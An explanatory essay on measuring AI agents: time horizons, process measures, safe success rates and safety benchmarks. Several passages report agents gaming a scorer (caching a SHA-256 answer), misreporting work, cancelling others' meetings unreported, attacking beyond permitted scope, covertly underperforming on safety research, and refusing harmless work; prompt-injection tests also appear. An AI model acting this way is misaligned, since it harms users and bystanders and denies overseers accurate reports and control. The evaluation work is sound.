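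METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. The agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its usual form, with t for the human time and h for the horizon, the curve is

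P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%.

METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

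Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR warned that its previous set of tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, because too few tasks were that long. Adding long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

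#### From 50% to higher reliability

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% threshold leaves out reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. METR's graph put Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours for 50% success but only about 4 hours for 80%.

Those two points correspond to a slope of about 1 in the formula above, with natural logarithms. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be 16 hours divided by 99, or roughly 10 minutes. This is an extrapolation, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and with a true failure rate of 1%, failures caused by a few broken tasks could outnumber the real ones. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends are alike. That is a reasonable basis for forecasting, but a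 company deciding what to delegate today needs to know the current horizon at high reliability, and the 50% figure greatly overstates the length of task it can safely hand over.

A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether an agent gets consistent results when it repeats a task. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In six attempts at each task that takes people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third of the tasks, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would pass all six on fewer than 2% of the tasks. GPT-5 was therefore far more consistent than its 50% figure might suggest, and its users would gain a lot from learning which third it could do reliably.

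#### Beyond software

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score. METR lists several ways they differ from ordinary work, which Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph*. The tasks involve no other agents, rarely require care with a limited resource, and seldom penalize a single mistake. Because recovering from mistakes greatly raises success on long tasks, forgiving tasks probably produce longer time horizons than unforgiving ones would.

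METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons themselves are very different lengths. It expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The agents it tested also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. The November update added tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

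Figures from inside AI companies show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Even on the shorter tasks, the success rate remained below 50%, while METR was measuring horizons of up to 27 hours.

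In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that projections from METR's data are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave METR's projections three to four times longer. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, partly because company staff sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure for this.

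### Process measures for long research tasks

A final score on a twelve-hour task gives a developer little idea of where the agent lost time or threw away good work. Li and colleagues tried to find out by testing seven models on 36 tasks, such as training a model or speeding up GPU code. Each task starts from a working but poor solution, and a program scores the agent's version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with that starting point and an expert's solution. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 756 runs.

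The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 in average score but only 0.122 when each model was scored on its best run of three. Li and colleagues conclude that current models differ more in reliability than in peak performance. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because taking the best run narrows the gap between a strong agent and a weak one even when they differ only in ordinary success rate. For example, two agents that pass each task 80% and 50% of the time are 30 points apart on single attempts but about 12 points apart on the best of three.

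The process measures add more. Fixed rules compute them from the scores and error messages logged during the run, without a language model as judge. Solution framing depends on how early and how high the best score so far climbs. Execution depends on how often a revision runs and gives correct results, with a deduction for failed builds. Feedback control combines the share of the best score that survives to the end with how fully and quickly the agent recovers from setbacks. Two models with nearly equal final scores had different profiles:

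| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Scored revisions per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Credit for recovering from setbacks | 61% | 32% |

The last two rows suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro is not better at using feedback, although it appears to be. It made few revisions, so it had few chances for setbacks, and it recovered from them less well than GPT-5.5 did. When a run has no setbacks, the rules score feedback control on retention alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a short, smooth run can therefore earn a high score without any test of recovery.

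Used with that caution, the measures can help researchers find a remedy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept only 80% of its best score on average, the lowest share among the seven models, so it was finding better solutions than it delivered. In a separate experiment on 19 tasks, Li and colleagues let each model reuse lessons it wrote after an earlier task. DeepSeek's lessons stressed checking results and rolling back bad changes. Its zero-scoring runs fell from 13 of 57 to none, and its average score rose by 0.093.

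Faults in the scoring program also affect these measures. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to speed up the standard SHA-256 calculation. Instead, it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test, which raised its best score by 0.62 without making the calculation faster. Measures based on that score would record a large, well-preserved improvement. Li and colleagues reviewed the best solution for each model and task, 252 in all, and found such shortcuts in 16 and a novel method in only 3.

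Process measures like these also need a score after every revision, which most errands don't provide, unlike these research tasks. For the booking assistant, a developer would have to write intermediate checks by hand, such as whether it read the calendar before choosing a slot. OSWorld 2.0 similarly uses about 27 checkpoints per task.

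## Safety: completing a task and completing it without harm

A checkpoint can also record whether the booking assistant asked before it paid. In the earlier example, the assistant that skipped this question still passed. A grader that also checks the rules can report the safe success rate, which is the share of attempts that complete the task and break no safety rule:

safe success rate = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + c_N s_N) / N

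Here cᵢ is 1 if attempt i completed the task, and sᵢ is 1 if it broke no rule. Suppose two assistants each attempt 100 errands:

| | A: no rule broken | A: rule broken | B: no rule broken | B: rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 62 | 3 | 45 | 20 |
| Not completed | 33 | 2 | 25 | 10 |

Both have a success rate of 65%, but their safe success rates are 62% and 45%. All four cells matter. An assistant that does nothing breaks no rules, so it would look ideal if judged only by the share of attempts that break rules. Its safe success rate would be zero, but that measure also scores an abandoned page the same as a payment the user never approved.

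The safe success rate covers harmless requests from ordinary users. Refusing harmful requests is a different property, because the agent fails if it completes the task. The search agents that became more harmful as they became more useful were failing this kind of test. Resistance to attack is a third property, which matters when the user's request is harmless but someone else has planted instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

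None of these rates measures severity. If assistant B's 20 unsafe completions were unnecessary notifications and assistant A's three were payments to the wrong account, A would be more dangerous. A developer who can score the severity of each kind of harm can calculate the expected harm per errand by multiplying each kind's probability by its score and adding the results.

### ShellBench

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) scored correctness and safety on the same everyday tasks. They began with more than 10 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share, grouped similar ones, and had developers build 100 tasks from the common groups. Each task has a short request and a cluttered workspace, with a median of 188 files. Some files are out of date, and some workspaces contain phishing emails. Four people besides the developer reviewed each task.

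In one task, the agent writes to a clinic about an appointment. A private calendar entry helps it choose a time, but mentioning that entry in the reply breaks a safety criterion.

GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the tasks against 340 correctness criteria and 381 safety criteria, and code tests graded the other ten. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task, so ShellBench's pass rate is already a safe success rate. Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model did not run in one harness, which left 53,100 runs:

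| | Met every safety criterion | Failed a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Met every correctness criterion | 23,552 (44.4%) | 2,589 (4.9%) |
| Failed a correctness criterion | 21,197 (39.9%) | 5,751 (10.8%) |

The judge could not decide the other 11 runs. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, apparently including ten of those 11, 9.9% failed a safety criterion. Ignoring safety would have raised the reported average success rate from 44% to 49%.

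That difference of five points is an average, and it was much larger for some models. In the table below, the "ignoring safety" column is calculated from the pass rate and the share of correct runs that were unsafe:

| Model | Correct and safe | Correct, ignoring safety | Unsafe, all runs | Unsafe, correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 67% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 66% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
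| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 66% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 68% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 51% | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 55% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 38% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 27% | 24.4% | 20.7% |

Gemini 4 Carbon would have come first on correctness alone. Its lead of about a point over GPT-6 Astra could easily be chance with only 100 tasks, but the two models are at least level on correctness, and Gemini's pass rate is lower because of the safety criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full have nearly equal pass rates, but Opus was correct more often, and its correct runs were unsafe twice as often as Muse's.

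Gemini's safety failure rate of 20.6% partly reflects a technical problem. In two of the harnesses, about 13% of its runs left no files, and those runs failed every criterion, including the safety ones. Without such runs, its rate falls to 15.8%, compared with 9.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The 95% interval for the remaining gap is roughly 2 to 12 percentage points, so Gemini is probably less safe on these tasks, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

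The choice of harness made little difference. Runs in Claude Code failed a safety criterion 3 percentage points more often than runs in Codex, and only half a point more often once Koc and colleagues excluded runs that left no files.

#### Three attempts at the same task

Agents passed 44.4% of single attempts, averaged over all combinations of model and harness. They passed at least one of three attempts on 61.2% of tasks and all three on 28.2%. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored 62.5%, 75.1% and 48.8% on the same measures, so on about a quarter of tasks it was both correct and safe in at least one attempt but not in all three.

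The figure for all three attempts matters most for safety, because the booking assistant can't take back a private detail it has already sent to the clinic.

#### What the safety figures measure

GPT-6.1 Sol judged other models' runs as well as its own, which ranked third. Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of individual criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts, and they agreed with the judge on 89.9% of 278 decisions. On safety criteria, people confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 failures. The judge may therefore be too strict about safety, although 17 decisions are too few to say by how much. When the judge repeatedly graded 40 unchanged submissions, six received both a pass and a fail.

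Some safety criteria also partly measure completeness. In the 20 tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often required a plan to cover a child's school pickup. Agents failed it in 422 of 531 attempts, and an answer that never mentioned the pickup counted as a failure. Koc and colleagues judge that an answer can fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in those tasks just by not mentioning the relevant issue.

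In a task about freight bills, 214 of 531 submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. ShellBench records such a recommendation as a failed safety criterion, just as it does a missing sentence about a pickup, and doesn't measure the harm that would follow from either. Its overall rate of 15.7% is therefore better read as a rate of breaking the tasks' safety requirements than as a rate of causing harm.

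### Whether safety tracks capability

Across the 12 models in ShellBench, those with higher pass rates generally had fewer safety failures. The rank correlation is about 0.7, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. But much of this correlation comes from the scoring itself, because an agent must meet the safety criteria to pass, and weaker agents fail some of those criteria just by leaving things out.

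A fairer comparison is between each model's correctness, ignoring safety, and the share of its correct runs that were unsafe. This lowers the correlation to about 0.2. But this comparison is also biased, because a weak model's correct runs probably come from easier tasks with fewer chances to do harm. The true correlation may lie between the two values, and Gemini 4 Carbon is a clear exception in both comparisons.

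#### ClawsBench

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, built working imitations of Gmail, Slack, and Google's calendar, documents and file storage. Twenty tasks measure ordinary success. Another 24 tempt the agent to do something harmful, such as forwarding confidential figures, and score from −1 to 1. A negative score counts as an unsafe action, and at least 0.8 counts as a safe completion. With full instructions, in the OpenClaw harness, the results were:

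| Model | Success, ordinary tasks | Unsafe action, safety tasks | Safe completion, safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

Safety showed no clear relationship with capability here. The most successful model took unsafe actions as often as the least successful one. But the ranges are wide (8% to 40% for Opus and 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4), and six models are too few to establish a moderate relationship in either direction.

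GPT-5.4's low rate is also partly due to refusing harmless work. It treated a warning from the imitation software, "Authentication is disabled", as an order to stop, and refused 39 runs across 21 tasks. In a different harness, it continued despite the same warning. Without instructions for using the services, the six models could hardly do anything, so each took unsafe actions in at most 4% of runs and succeeded at no more than 8% of ordinary tasks.

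Instructions about the services made agents more capable, but the agents also took more unsafe actions. Adding a prompt with ten rules, five of them about safety, offset this increase but sometimes backfired. For example, one legal document told agents not to amend contracts until clients had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, noticed this restriction, mistook it for the kind of planted instruction that the safety rules told it to ignore, and changed all five contracts.

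#### The Singapore–Korea test of data leakage

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three unnamed models on 12 routine jobs, such as welcoming a new employee or answering a customer. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe how each institute built its own test software and ran every model ten times on each job. Combining all 12 jobs gives these shares of runs:

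| Test software | Model | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 54% | 49% | 19% |
| Singapore | B | 66% | 81% | 48% |
| Singapore | C | 57% | 46% | 21% |
| Korea | A | 56% | 49% | 18% |
| Korea | B | 51% | 77% | 33% |
| Korea | C | 47% | 43% | 23% |

The most capable model was also the safest in Singapore's software, but not in Korea's. In Singapore's, model B was both the most correct and the safest. In Korea's, model A was fully correct most often but had the lowest share of runs that were both correct and safe, and model B was again the safest. The safety finding was therefore more consistent across the two than the ranking by correctness.

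Correctness and safety can conflict. In one task, a pushy customer whose laptop is late asks who the supplier is and what it charges, which the agent is not allowed to reveal. In Singapore's software, models A and C met every correctness criterion but were never fully safe. Model B was slightly less correct but met every safety criterion.

An agent's own account was not reliable evidence of safety either. In a refund job, one agent reasoned that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags, listed those flags in its message to the customer, and then reported that it had not revealed them.

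#### Completion under policy

ST-WebAgentBench attaches rules to 375 web tasks, such as obtaining the user's consent. Its main measure, completion under policy, counts only tasks that the agent finishes while obeying the rules, so it is another form of safe success rate. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, this rate is less than two thirds of the ordinary completion rate. Agents therefore broke a rule in more than a third of the tasks they completed, compared with about a tenth in ShellBench. An average over agents can't show whether the more capable ones obeyed more often.

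The difference between a third and a tenth doesn't show that agents became safer, because the tasks, rules and models all differ. The tests also treat an agent that does nothing differently. In ShellBench, a run that leaves no files fails the safety criteria. In ClawsBench, a run in which the agent does nothing scores 0, which counts as neither unsafe nor a safe completion. Baek and colleagues exclude a safety criterion if the agent never reached the step it concerns, and report how often this happened, up to 19% of the time for one model. Of the three approaches, theirs makes it easiest to tell a careful agent from an idle one, if readers look at both the safety result and the exclusion rate.

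### Harm that the task's grader does not look for

A safe success rate covers only the rules its designers wrote down, but the user's task may also affect people who have no part in it. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 cases in which the agent needs a resource, such as disk space or a meeting room, that another running task is already using. The agent has enough access to stop the other task but has not been given permission to do so. A program then checks both tasks.

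Across 17 models, the agent completed its own task but made another task fail in 44.5% of runs. In one run, an agent had to book a room for a client meeting of eight people. It cancelled a team's recurring meeting to free the only suitable room, sent the invitations, and reported only that the client meeting was booked. In 31.9% of the runs where an agent succeeded but made another task fail, the final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. A grader that checked only whether the agent completed its own task would have passed all of these runs.

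Telling agents not to affect existing tasks reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. Xie and colleagues designed every case to contain a conflict, so the 44.5% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work.

#### Attacks outside the permitted scope

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute tested it in simulated security exercises that permitted attacks on only some systems. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and went ahead anyway. A score for reaching the exercise's goal would not distinguish these runs from ones that stayed within scope.

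No real attack took place, and the institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards. It also noted that the model may have acted differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

OpenAI's own test of overstepping gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI reports that when the task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both results may be right, because the tests covered different situations, but a developer who had run only one of them would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which model was safer. OpenAI later cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay within its authorised scope reliably enough.

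#### Weaker work without saying so

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did less than it could on safety research without telling the researchers. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the company's test. Researchers prepared pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two.

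A success rate of 10% looks like a lack of ability, and only comparison with the matched task shows that the model could do more. Excluding open refusals left a gap of 5 points, but excluding every run in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt left less than 1 point. This suggests, but does not prove, that doubts about the work caused the weaker results.

OpenAI found no evidence that the model was deliberately obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a staff member who suggests that the model found the tasks questionable but avoided refusing openly. The company's monitors mostly failed to flag the behaviour. An ordinary safety criterion would probably miss it too, because the agent takes no forbidden action, even though it breaks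 the rule that an agent should say what it has left undone.

The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the graders used in that training also scored secretly giving less help more favourably than openly refusing or helping fully. OpenAI has not established that this grader caused the problem.

### Whether separate safety benchmarks are enough

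A defender of success rates can answer that nobody expects one number to cover safety, since developers can report success on one benchmark and safety on others. Li, Fung and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent safety published between 2023 and early 2026.

Some safety properties need specialised tests. Everyday tasks contain few harmful requests or planted instructions, so a developer who wants to measure refusal or resistance to attack has to create those situations. Specialised tests can also focus on dangerous moments that rarely arise in everyday tasks.

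But 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused everything could get an excellent result on most of them. Another 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them in one score, and one tests whether agents refuse harmless requests. Only two of the 40 weight failures by severity.

Separate scores also can't be combined into a safe success rate. Assistant B completed 65% of errands and broke a rule in 30%. From those figures alone, its safe success rate could be anywhere from 35%, if every violation occurred in a completed errand, to 65%, if none did. Multiplying the success and safety rates, which assumes the two are independent, can also mislead. For model A in Korea's software, this would give about 27%, but 18% of runs were both correct and safe. When success and safety are measured on different tasks, as in ClawsBench, even a range like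 assistant B's can't be calculated.

Safety benchmarks also disagree with one another. In the survey's own experiment, Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on four of them and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the tests rank the models in the same order. Four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25, and these four benchmarks scored 0.10. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests, and the safest on AgentDojo, a test of planted instructions.

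This result deserves some caution. On InjecAgent, another test of planted instructions, ten of the 12 models had no failures, so its scores barely distinguish them. The AgentDojo figures are also surprising, because Claude Opus 4.6 followed the planted instructions in every AgentDojo case but in none of the 50 InjecAgent cases, and in ClawsBench it never obeyed an instruction planted in a document.

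Li, Fung and colleagues take the AgentDojo scores as evidence of real weakness because the ranking was similar across most of the benchmark's simulated workplaces. But the ranking would be just as consistent if they had read the security score the wrong way round, since that mistake would affect every workplace equally. Even without the AgentDojo results, there would be no reason to expect a model that refuses harmful requests to handle a customer's private data carefully. Refusal and attacks need separate benchmarks, but these don't replace checking safety on the tasks the agent will do.

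### The limits of testing for rare harms

Even a test with the right rules can miss a harm that occurs rarely. Suppose the booking assistant sends money to the wrong person with probability p on each errand, and the errands are independent. The chance of seeing no such payment in n errands is

P(no harm in n runs) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent causes harm in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A developer who sees no harm in 300 runs can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, n clean runs rule out rates above roughly 3/n at the same confidence level. An assistant that handles 100,000 errands a month could pass the 300-run test and still make up to about 1,000 wrong payments a month. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

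Published safety tests are often much smaller. Using a slightly more cautious method, Li, Fung and colleagues give an upper limit of 7% on the failure rate of the ten models that had no failures in 50 InjecAgent cases. ShellBench is large overall, but most models made only 45 attempts at each task. If a model never broke a particular safety rule in those 45 attempts, it could still break that rule up to about 6% of the time.

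These limits also assume independent runs. Running 100 tasks three times each provides less information than running 300 different tasks once, because an agent that handles a task safely once will probably do so again. If repeats always gave the same result, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the upper limit would rise from 1% to 3%.

Rare harms can matter more than common ones. An agent with a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 on each errand loses as much on average as an agent that loses $10 every time. A developer would notice the $10 loss on the first run but would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the $10,000 loss.

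Developers can find such failures sooner by creating the dangerous situation deliberately, as CLASHBench does. The result is then the probability of harm given that situation. To estimate the risk in use, they also need to know how often the situation arises:

P(harm) = P(situation) × P(harm given the situation)

If one errand in 1,000 involved a conflict over a room, and the assistant cancelled someone else's meeting in 44.5% of those conflicts, it would do so about once in every 2,250 errands. The developer could measure the cancellation rate with a few hundred staged conflicts, but would need records of real use to measure how often conflicts occur.

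## Testing the parts and testing the whole

Staging a conflict over a meeting room lets a developer measure one part of a risk at a time. Developers can also test the agent's screen reading, planning and tool calls separately, then estimate how often the whole agent will succeed.

Suppose the booking assistant has three parts. An image encoder reads the clinic's page, a language model picks the slot, and a payment module pays the deposit. Each part works correctly on 95% of errands. If an errand needs all three and their errors are independent, the success rate is

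0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

As with the steps of a long task, the real rate can be higher or lower.

### How errors in different parts combine

The parts may fail on the same errands. If a cluttered page makes all three fail on the same 5%, the assistant succeeds on the other 95%, whereas it succeeds on only 85% if each part fails on a different 5%. Overlapping errors therefore help when every part has to work, but they do harm when one part has to catch another's mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 5% of wrong payments would both miss only 0.25% if their errors were independent, but 5% if they always missed the same ones.

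Testing one agent at a time can't reveal this kind of overlap. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which each of nine agents chose which service to use. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. For two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results were very different.

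Parts can also correct each other. If the encoder misreads a price, the payment page may show the discrepancy and prompt the assistant to look again. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 489 software problems. The agents set up the software environment, wrote the fix and wrote tests for it, first as separate tasks and then in one session. In the combined session, solve rates dropped sharply and the agents did worse at writing tests. But they did better at the earlier stages, because later stages exposed errors that they could go back and fix.

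Gains from improving separate parts don't necessarily add up. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) changed four parts of a coding agent's harness, first one at a time and then all together. Three of the changes, each made alone, raised the score by a total of 11.1 points, but all four together raised it by only 7.3. The paper attributes the shortfall to several changes making the agent repeat the same checks, which used up its steps. The fourth change, a new system prompt, lowered the score on its own, which may also account for part of the shortfall.

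Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, because it changes the situations that each part meets. Suppose the training clinic has a compact calendar that is quick to open and easy to read, so the policy learns to open compact calendars wherever it finds them. At other clinics they are harder to read, and the encoder gets them right only 70% of the time. If the assistant now opens one on 40% of errands, the encoder's accuracy in use is

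0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85

and the product for the three parts falls from 86% to about 77%. The encoder itself has not changed, and it would still score 95% on its old test, which contained only full pages.

### Four gaps between test and use

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose a way to sort such mismatches. They borrow it from robotics, where engineers have long studied why policies trained in simulators do worse on real machines. The gap for a policy π is

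G(π) = score in simulation − score in use

with the same measure in both places. They attribute the gap to differences in what the agent observes, which actions it has, how the environment responds (the transition), and what counts as success (the reward). For the booking assistant, the four gaps might look like this:

| Gap | In the developer's test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Requests in English, clean screenshots | A request in Chinese, a banner covering some slots |
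| Action | One payment tool | Two payment tools with the same name and different arguments |
| Transition | Every tool call succeeds at once | The payment times out after the bank has taken the money |
| Reward | A correct booking scores 1 | The user also cares about fees and delays |

This is a research agenda, not an experiment, but it includes a useful example from a study of tool calling in several languages. When instructions changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but then filled in a value in Chinese where the software expected English. Separate tests of comprehension and tool choice could both miss this fault.

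*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), by a team that shares two members with the previous one, measured all four gaps. It applied 22 kinds of change to 199 short tool-calling tasks and tested 21 models, most of them small. Typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5%, a failed first tool call by roughly 30%, and changes in the "reward" category by roughly 40%. That category is narrower here than in the table above and covers misleading tool names and descriptions, including advertised prices and response times.

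Observation changes did little damage in this benchmark but a great deal in the multilingual example, so a gap's category is a poor guide to its severity. The four gaps also interact in ways that testing each one alone would miss. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on altered requests, tool lists and descriptions, but never on failed calls. It still closed about 27% of the transition gap left by the same training on clean data. Combinations can also do harm. The robot policies lost more from paired scene changes than expected from their separate effects.

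### From a safe plan to an unsafe action

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, tested household agents at three levels to find out where safety breaks down. At the level of meaning, a model translates a written safety rule into a logical formula. For example, the rule against having kitchen paper near a hot oven becomes

G(OvenOn → ¬Nearby(Oven, KitchenPaper))

where G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". A program checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to the correct one. At the plan level, the model lists the intermediate goals for a task, and a program checks the list against the rules. At the trajectory level, the agent carries out its actions in a simulated home, and a program checks what happened, including physical distances.

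The table shows the five language models that went through all three levels. "Both" is the safe success rate.

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plan: success | Plan: safe | Plan: both | Trajectory: success | Trajectory: safe | Trajectory: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 67.8% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 88.2% | 91.9% | 87.7% | 60.2% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
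| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 85.5% | 91.2% | 84.6% | 55.3% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 76.3% | 58.0% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% | 88.8% | 54.7% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

Models that translated the rules better generally made safer plans, but neither skill predicted how well a model did in the simulated home. DeepSeek-V3.1 was best at translating rules and at planning, yet only 15.0% of its attempts in the simulated home were both successful and safe. GPT-5.5 did best there, although it ranked fourth at translating rules.

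The drop from plan to trajectory does not cleanly measure the effect of execution, because the two levels used different simulators and different tasks. The case studies are better evidence of how plans that look safe go wrong. In one, the plan was to pick up a wine bottle and then open an overhead cabinet. Both steps looked safe, but the robot caused a collision when it tried to open the cabinet while holding the bottle. Reversing the steps would not always help, since the open door might block the way to the bottle.

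In another set of 20 tasks, a robot had to carry a lit candle across a bathroom. The model chose the destination, and a separate controller moved the robot there, sometimes past towels and toilet paper. None of the 100 attempts with GPT-5 as the planner was both successful and safe. The controller reached its destinations competently, and a test with unlit objects would not have revealed a problem. Zhan and colleagues then added a rule that put out the candle whenever something flammable came into view. The rule worked in the example they show but failed on most of the 20 tasks, partly because the agent could not always see the towels.

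Gemini 2.5 Flash ran in two arrangements. In the first, it received a text list of objects and planned its actions in advance. In the second, it also received an image after every step and then chose the next one. The share of attempts that were both successful and safe rose from 15.2% to 28.8%, although the share that were successful, whether safe or not, fell from 58.0% to 51.5%. The model was the same, so the difference came from the way the surrounding software used it.

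### How much the harness matters

Researchers disagree about how much that software, the harness, affects results. Epoch AI, which calls it a scaffold, reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changes results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Its review of the benchmark concludes that the scaffold determines performance as much as the model's raw capabilities do.

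ShellBench, the test of everyday errands, seems to contradict this. Koc and colleagues compared 55 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses. The choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation among them, the choice of harness for 0.36%, and the interaction between the two for 4.0%. The interaction figure reflects how much better a harness suits some models than others, but it also includes chance.

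An invented example shows how both findings can be right:

| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 60% |
| Model C | 20% | 20% |

The two harnesses have the same average score, so the choice of harness explains none of the variation. The choice of model explains 94%, mostly because model C is so weak, and the interaction between model and harness explains the other 6%. But switching harnesses changes the scores of models A and B by 10 points each and reverses their order.

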